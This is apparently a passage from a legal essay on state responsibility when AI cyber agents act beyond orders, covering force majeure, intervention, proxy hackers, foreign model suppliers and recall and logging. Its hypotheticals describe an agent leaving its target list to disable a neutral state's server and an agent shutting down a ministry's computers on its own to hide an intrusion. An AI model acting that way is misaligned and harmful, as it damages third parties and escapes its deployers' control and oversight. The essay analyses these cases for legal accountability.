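Suppose State A's railway agent goes beyond its target list and disables a server in neutral State C. State A cannot escape responsibility by showing that it ordered the agent to stay out of State C. The ILC's rules make a state responsible for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Those rules concern people, but State A is responsible even if the agent does not count as an official, because State A's officers were acting for the state when they released it.

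State A might plead force majeure, which excuses conduct that an unforeseen event beyond a state's control made unavoidable. A state that accepted the risk cannot use this excuse. After the accidents at AI companies in 2026, a government would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent leaving its assigned network.

The existing rules work less well for intervention, which requires an intention to coerce. Suppose State A sends an agent to copy papers on a trade negotiation from a ministry in State C. Without orders, the agent shuts down the ministry's computers to hide the intrusion, and State C has to abandon the talks. On Haataja's analysis, State A has not committed a prohibited intervention, because it did not intend to coerce anyone. Most states could still call the shutdown a violation of sovereignty, but on the British view there may be no breach at all.

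A similar gap exists when a government works through private hackers. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that funding, training and equipping the Nicaraguan rebels did not by itself make the United States responsible for everything they did. The United States would have been responsible for their acts only in operations it effectively controlled. A government that tells hackers to attack a named power company is responsible for the attack. If the government only gives the hackers an AI agent and encourages them to cause trouble abroad, and the agent then selects the power company, the victim will find it harder to prove that the government directed that operation.

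Critics could use these examples to argue for a new rule that makes states responsible for any agent they supply. It would close the gap, but if written broadly, it could also cover a government that publishes a security tool in good faith. States already have a narrower rule against knowingly assisting another state's unlawful act. They could accept a similar duty for agents they give to private groups, but only where they know or should know how the group will use them.

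#### Running on a foreign company's model

The hackers of 2025, apparently working for China, used a model made by the American company Anthropic. The United States was not responsible for the campaign, because Anthropic is a private company and was not acting on government instructions. If Kazakhstan's government turned out to be behind the spying on Tajikistan, Kazakhstan would be responsible. The agent ran mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but that alone would not make China responsible.

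A country might have a duty to act if its government learns that hackers are using an AI model hosted there to cause serious harm abroad, but states disagree about whether that duty is binding in cyberspace. In one case, Anthropic acted without waiting for a government order. During a ten-day investigation, it closed the hackers' accounts as it found them, notified victims where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

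The same power gives a foreign company some control over a state's operation. If State A's agent depends on a model hosted abroad, the company could cut off access during the attack on the railway, perhaps after the agent has disabled one system but before it has restored another. State A would still be responsible for the result. If State A ran the model from downloaded weights, it would avoid this risk, but no outside company could stop the agent.

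A state that deploys an agent should be able to recall it without relying on the supplier. It should also keep a record of the agent's instructions and actions. If the agent enters the wrong country, the record would help the deploying state find and repair the damage, and would help the injured state show what happened. Governments may be reluctant to disclose records of secret operations, but without such records, even a state that wants to make amends may not know which computers its agent entered.
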